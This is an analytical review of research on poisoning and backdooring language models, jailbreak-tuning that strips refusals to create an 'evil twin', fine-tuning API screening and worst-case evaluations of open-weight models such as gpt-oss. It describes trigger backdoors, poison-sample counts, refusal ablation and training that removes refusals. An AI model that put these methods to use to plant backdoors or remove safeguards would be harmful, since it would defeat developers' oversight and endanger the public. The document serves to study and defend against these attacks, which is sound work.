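Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch. In the main runs, each model received about 20 tokens of text per parameter, a standard estimate of the most efficient ratio for a given amount of compute. The researchers scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents through the text to teach the model to produce gibberish after a trigger. They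 also trained the two smallest models on half and double the usual amount of text. They ran each setting three times, producing 72 models in total.

The attack worked at every model size with 250 poisoned documents, while 100 were too few. The team measured success by perplexity, which is higher when text is less predictable. A rise of 50 meant the text was noticeably garbled. With 250 or more documents, the trigger raised perplexity by over 200. Those 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the training tokens for the 600-million-parameter model and 0.00016% for the 13-billion-parameter model.

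The fine-tuning experiments gave similar results. The team trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to comply with harmful requests only when a trigger was present. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 examples to 100,000 barely changed how many poisoned examples the attack needed. An equation they fitted to these results implies that a dataset 100 times larger requires only three or four more poisoned examples, though they warn that many other equations could fit as well. GPT-3.5 Turbo behaved similarly. It took between 50 and 90 poisoned examples to make it switch to German after a trigger more than 80% of the time, whether the dataset had 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 examples in total.

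None of these fine-tuning experiments compared model sizes, so they don't replicate the Bowen trend. GPT-3.5 Turbo did need more harmful examples than Llama, but OpenAI doesn't publish enough about its fine-tuning service to explain the difference.

Bowen and colleagues kept the data the same, varied model size and measured how harmful the model became. In their pretraining runs, Souly and colleagues increased model size and clean data together, kept the number of poisoned documents the same and measured whether the backdoor worked. Souly and colleagues consider the findings compatible. The backdoor still worked in the larger models even though the poison was more diluted, so if dilution protects a model at all, greater size must have offset that protection.

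Their own experiments found almost no protection from dilution, which weakens that argument. If extra clean data does little, size has little to offset, and the simplest reading is that size hardly mattered for this backdoor. Bowen and colleagues also found their weakest trend with the code backdoor. However, gibberish may be too easy to learn to reveal a difference between models. The team also tested no number of poisoned examples between 100 and 250, so they could have missed a modest effect of size on the minimum needed. Both studies are evidence against the hope that larger models will be safer because each poisoned example is a smaller part of their training data.

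In the same experiments, lowering the learning rate for GPT-3.5 Turbo by a factor of 16 raised the number of poisoned examples needed for the German backdoor from 20 to 90. Bowen and colleagues used one learning rate for every size of model, which could have exaggerated their trend if that rate suited large models better than small ones, or hidden part of it if the rate suited large models worse.

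Later fine-tuning work mostly supports measuring poisoned data by the number of examples instead of their percentage. In *SilentCall* (2026), Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues varied the amounts of poisoned and clean data separately over 161 runs and found that the number of poisoned examples determined whether a backdoor took hold. *The 'Sure' Trap* (2025) reports a threshold of around 50 poisoned examples for datasets of 1,000 to 10,000 examples and for Llama models with 1 billion and 8 billion parameters. But the number isn't the only factor. In *Homeopathic Learning* (2026), with the size of the training set fixed, the backdoor effect first rose and then fell as the poisoned share grew.

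### Other tests of model size

Evidence before the Bowen study was mixed. As Bowen and colleagues recount, Alexander Wan and colleagues (2023) poisoned three sizes of Tk-Instruct. When they taught the models to label negative documents as positive, the 770-million-parameter version made the error 40% of the time, and the 3-billion and 11-billion versions nearly always did. When they tried to ruin performance on other tasks, it fell about equally in the two smaller versions and less in the largest. Both results come from only three models and lack error bars, so they are weak evidence about the effect of size in general.

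No one appears to have directly repeated the Bowen experiment. The closest fine-tuning evidence from 2026 is in *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models*, which found no clear trend between 1 billion and 4 billion parameters. Tests over such a narrow range could miss a slope as shallow as 0.063.

The strongest support comes from pretraining. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, trained three models on the same amount of text, 0.1% of it poisoned, then trained them on only clean data to act as agents that run commands on a computer. In the most effective version of the attack, the backdoor worked on 13.1% of test prompts for the 0.6-billion-parameter model, 51.9% for the 1.7-billion one and 92.7% for the 4-billion one. A prompt counted as a success if any of 32 attempts produced the malicious command, so the percentages are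 higher than they would be for a single attempt. Hu and colleagues suggest that larger models better retain a rare association through later training.

*Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) found nearly the opposite. Its poisoned text favoured one named entity over another, and after pretraining the effect was roughly the same at every model size. After instruction tuning, the 65-million-parameter model kept about 40% of the effect, while the 709-million and 1.3-billion-parameter models kept less than 15%. Clean training may remove a general preference more easily than a response tied to a trigger, but the studies differ in too many other ways to be sure.

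*A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning* (2026) fitted curves for four model sizes at several points in pretraining and found that sensitivity to poison depended on both model size and how far training had progressed. A comparison between model sizes at one checkpoint might therefore not hold at another.

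## What did the findings mean for fine-tuning services, and how were they received?

The experiments on model size used open-weight models. Bowen and colleagues also tested commercial models, where the company can inspect both the dataset and the fine-tuned model. They used OpenAI's API to fine-tune GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4, GPT-4o mini and GPT-4o on the same three poisoned datasets for five epochs, with no jailbreak added.

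GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 became moderately harmful after training on the harmful answers. OpenAI tested the poisoned copies of GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini after training and disabled them, so they have no scores. Their scores would probably not have been low, since OpenAI's test had flagged the models.

Political bias was easier to teach. GPT-4 and GPT-4o came close to the maximum score after training on 5,000 examples, of which at most 100 were hostile answers about Joe Biden. The test questions were also about Biden, so the result doesn't show that the models became partisan beyond their opinion of him. A company that checked its new model only for refusals would still miss a change like this.

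The code backdoor mostly failed. Only GPT-4o mini learned it to a moderate degree, and only at a 2% poisoning rate. It learned to write flawed code when the prompt gave a particular year, but nothing in the test suggests that it was concealing a goal. Bowen and colleagues therefore read too much into the result when they call it a proof of concept for how leading models might learn deceptive alignment, in which a model only pretends to share its developers' aims.

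### Missed attacks and false alarms

OpenAI's screening caught some of the poisoned jobs, but it missed others and blocked some harmless ones. Some errors of both kinds are unavoidable. A stricter filter catches more attacks but also blocks more honest customers. OpenAI hasn't published full details of its system, but Bowen and colleagues suspect that it avoids stricter dataset screening for this reason.

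The trade-off is worse because attacks are rare. Suppose, for illustration, that 100 of every 100,000 fine-tuning jobs are malicious, and that a filter catches 90% of them but wrongly flags 2% of the honest jobs. It would block 90 attacks and 1,998 honest jobs, so about 96% of the blocked jobs would be honest. Any filter for a rare event has the same problem. The other ten attacks would still get through, and an attacker who fails can try again.

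Testing the finished model involves less guesswork, because the company observes what the model does instead of predicting how the training data will affect it. But even harmless data can weaken safeguards, so a company may correctly block a model as unsafe even though the customer did nothing wrong. The customer then has no obvious way to fix the problem.

Murphy and colleagues suggest adjusting how strict screening is for each model, based on how easily it loses its safeguards. Their Gemini results support this, since the newer model lost its safeguards with much less harmful data than the older one. A company would have to run the attacks on each new model to find out how strict the screening should be.

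### The "evil twin" argument

In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, an open-weight reasoning model. Two weeks later, Murphy, Garriga-Alonso and colleagues (2025) reported in *Illusory Safety* that they had jailbreak-tuned a version of R1, along with GPT-4o, Claude 3 Haiku and Gemini 1.5 Pro. Before fine-tuning, the models refused almost every harmful request and scored no higher than 6% for harmfulness. Afterwards, they all scored above 80%.

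The researchers fine-tuned a 70-billion-parameter Llama model that DeepSeek had trained to imitate R1. They tested the full 671-billion-parameter R1 only with jailbreak prompts. The full model would probably not have resisted fine-tuning either, but the report's claim about R1 is based on the smaller model.

FAR.AI argued from these results that how often a model refuses requests reveals little about how it will behave after someone fine-tunes it. Fine-tuning removes refusals cheaply and leaves most of the model's ability intact, so a bad actor can obtain a copy that is about as capable as the original and willing to help with anything. FAR.AI calls this copy the model's "evil twin". If the developer has published the weights, it can't take them back once the danger becomes clear.

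Murphy and colleagues conclude that anyone deciding whether to release a fine-tunable model should treat it as "the most dangerous possible version of that model". They also worry that safeguards that look solid encourage risk compensation, where people accept more dangerous models because they feel protected. The July 2025 paper on jailbreak-tuning goes further, asking companies and policymakers to view the release of any fine-tunable model as the release of its evil twin.

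Given these findings, developers should measure a model's dangerous abilities before and after adding safety training, assume in their risk assessments that the model will help with any request, and attack it in many ways before release. Bowen and colleagues had already called in October 2024 for jailbreak-tuning to become a standard part of this testing. Murphy and colleagues add that developers should write formal assurance cases, structured arguments that the model could not cause severe harm even if every safeguard failed.

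For closed models, the February report recommends an output filter, which checks each answer before the customer sees it. It argues that even a simple filter would have stopped the report's own attacks.

That advice is hard to reconcile with the evil twin claim. A customer of a fine-tuning API never holds the weights, so the company can filter the answers, close the account or delete the model. It can do none of this to someone who has downloaded the weights. The claim is therefore almost literally true of open-weight models, but for closed models it depends on how well the company monitors what its customers' models produce. Murphy and colleagues reply that no known method guarantees safety against more sophisticated attacks. That may be true, but even an imperfect filter can make misuse slower and riskier.

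### Testing models without their safeguards

FAR.AI built software to make such tests easier. Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues (2025), in *The Safety Gap Toolkit*, estimate how much danger a model's safeguards are holding back:

effective dangerous capability = accuracy × compliance

safety gap = effective dangerous capability without safeguards − effective dangerous capability with safeguards

Accuracy is the share of correct answers on a multiple-choice test of knowledge relevant to biological, chemical or cyber attacks. Compliance is the share of openly dangerous requests that the model agrees to answer. The toolkit removes safeguards by fine-tuning or by refusal ablation, which edits the model's weights to erase the internal signal for refusing.

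For example, if a model gets 70% of the test right and complies with 10% of the requests, its effective dangerous capability is 0.07. If removing its safeguards raises compliance to 90% and leaves accuracy unchanged, the figure becomes 0.63 and the safety gap is 0.56.

Dombrowski and colleagues found that the gap widened with size across Llama-3 models from 1 billion to 405 billion parameters. Larger models know more, so the gap would widen even if refusals were equally easy to remove at every size. This finding is therefore different from the trend that larger models learn harmful behaviour faster.

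The measure is rough because each question has four options, so a model that knew nothing but complied with every request would score about 0.25 by guessing. In *A Toolkit for Estimating the Safety-Gap*, Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues (2025) would have preferred to use realistic dangerous questions with answers from experts, but they knew of no such test, and publishing one could be dangerous. They also note that the toolkit did not include jailbreak-tuning at its release.

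All four of the toolkit's creators worked at FAR.AI, so the toolkit isn't evidence that anyone else had taken up the argument. They reviewed other developers' disclosures and found no sign that Meta, Alibaba or DeepSeek had tested their open-weight models with the safeguards removed.

OpenAI did so a month later. In August 2025 it released gpt-oss, a pair of open-weight models. In the *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), OpenAI accepts that a rigorous risk assessment should cover the ways a malicious party could feasibly modify the weights, including by fine-tuning. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, describe how the company tried this on the larger model. They assumed an attacker who had technical skill, good training software and a computing budget of millions of dollars, but who could not build such a model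 from scratch.

They first used reinforcement learning to reward compliance with unsafe requests, which cut refusals to nearly 0% without lowering the model's scores on general benchmarks. An evil twin is only as capable as the original model, but they then tried to make the model better at causing harm. They trained one version on biology problems with access to a web browser, and another on hacking puzzles with access to a computer terminal.

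The biology results show that testing the released model can be misleading. On a set of long-answer questions about biological threats, the released gpt-oss scored zero because it refused to answer, while the retrained version beat the approximate expert baseline of 20%. The retrained version did worse than experts at finding errors in laboratory protocols. OpenAI's closed model o3 outscored it on all but one of the internal biology tests, but the two performed about equally in outside tests by the non-profit SecureBio.

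The hacking version barely improved. Without hints, no model in the comparison, including o3, completed any of the exercises on a simulated network. The original gpt-oss had never refused the hacking tests, so it had no refusals to remove. Most failures came from general weaknesses such as using time poorly and giving up too early. This fits FAR.AI's view that once a model's refusals are gone, its ability limits what it can do.

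OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group concluded that the retrained model stayed below "High" capability in both areas. In biology, "High" means giving novices meaningful help to create known threats. Wallace and colleagues say the results contributed to the decision to release gpt-oss.

This is the kind of evaluation that FAR.AI had asked for, but the paper cites none of FAR.AI's work and is not evidence of its influence. The evaluation may have underestimated the worst case, because the training data was fairly small and the tools were basic. It may also have overstated gpt-oss's advance over rival open-weight models, because Wallace and colleagues did not give those models the same malicious training. They warn that if developers judge each release only against the models already available, a series of small steps could reach a dangerous level without any one step seeming to increase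 risk much.

### How far do the results reach?

The February report had no comments on LessWrong, a forum where many AI safety researchers post, about eight months after it appeared, according to the site's *Jailbreaking (AIs)* page. FAR.AI itself has described the research's limits most clearly.

StrongREJECT doesn't check whether answers are correct, and the R1 experiments show why that matters. One fine-tuned copy scored over 93% for harmfulness and refused only 1.7% of requests, but Murphy and colleagues read its answers and found that the model had stopped reasoning and the quality of its answers had dropped sharply. They reported a lower-scoring copy whose answers they had checked by hand.

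In the July paper, Murphy and colleagues accept that once every model scores near the top of the scale, the key question is how capable the models are of causing harm. The gpt-oss study partly answers this for one model, using a mix of threat-related questions and harmless stand-ins for dangerous tasks.

The jailbreak-tuning experiments also tested only question answering, not agents. To cause harm, an agent must be able to complete a task as well as willing to try, as the failed hacking exercises show. But the weaknesses that limited gpt-oss were those of a 2025 model, and developers are working to fix them because they affect honest users too.

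A further objection is that companies did not always let customers fine-tune their best models. Claude 3 Haiku was the strongest Claude model open to fine-tuning, but Anthropic had stronger ones that customers could only query. The results for Haiku therefore do not show that a customer could strip the safeguards from Anthropic's best model. The objection applies less to OpenAI, which let customers fine-tune GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, and not at all to developers who publish their weights. Those developers mattered more by 2026. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* puts GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model, only a few months behind OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in capability.

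Identity checks and monitoring might also limit misuse of a closed model after fine-tuning. FAR.AI's experiments measured what the models would answer but not how long a company would let a customer keep asking, so they do not show how much these measures help. An attacker who needs one answer is harder to stop with these measures than one who needs weeks of assistance.

Murphy and colleagues write that they shared their findings with "some affected companies" before publication to give them time to add safeguards. They do not name the companies or describe any replies, so readers cannot tell from the paper whether the warning changed any company's screening.

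### OpenAI winds down fine-tuning

OpenAI has since begun to close the fine-tuning service that FAR.AI attacked. According to OpenAI's *Deprecations* page, organisations that had never used self-serve fine-tuning have been unable to start since 7 May 2026. On 2 July, the company also stopped accepting new jobs from organisations that had not queried a fine-tuned model in the previous 60 days. The remaining customers can create jobs until 6 January 2027. Existing fine-tuned models will keep working until OpenAI retires their base models.

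The notice gives no safety reason for the decision and does not link it to research on poisoning. A customer who quoted the company's email in *OpenAI's self-serve fine-tuning availability*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, guessed that the aim was to save money. The notice is as consistent with that guess as with a safety motive.

The retirements also make the original work harder to check. OpenAI set 23 October 2026 as the shutdown date for the versions of GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 that Bowen and colleagues had poisoned. Other researchers can still repeat the open-weight experiments as long as someone keeps a copy of the weights.

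OpenAI's decision doesn't apply to other providers. The attacks on Gemini ran through Google's Vertex AI service, and those on Claude 3 Haiku through Amazon Bedrock. At the time of the 2025 paper, Bedrock screened fine-tuning jobs and Vertex AI did not, but either may have changed since, so those results don't establish how the services work in December 2026. Companies that fine-tune open-weight models for customers can also screen jobs, but this protects less because a customer they reject can download the same weights and train them elsewhere.
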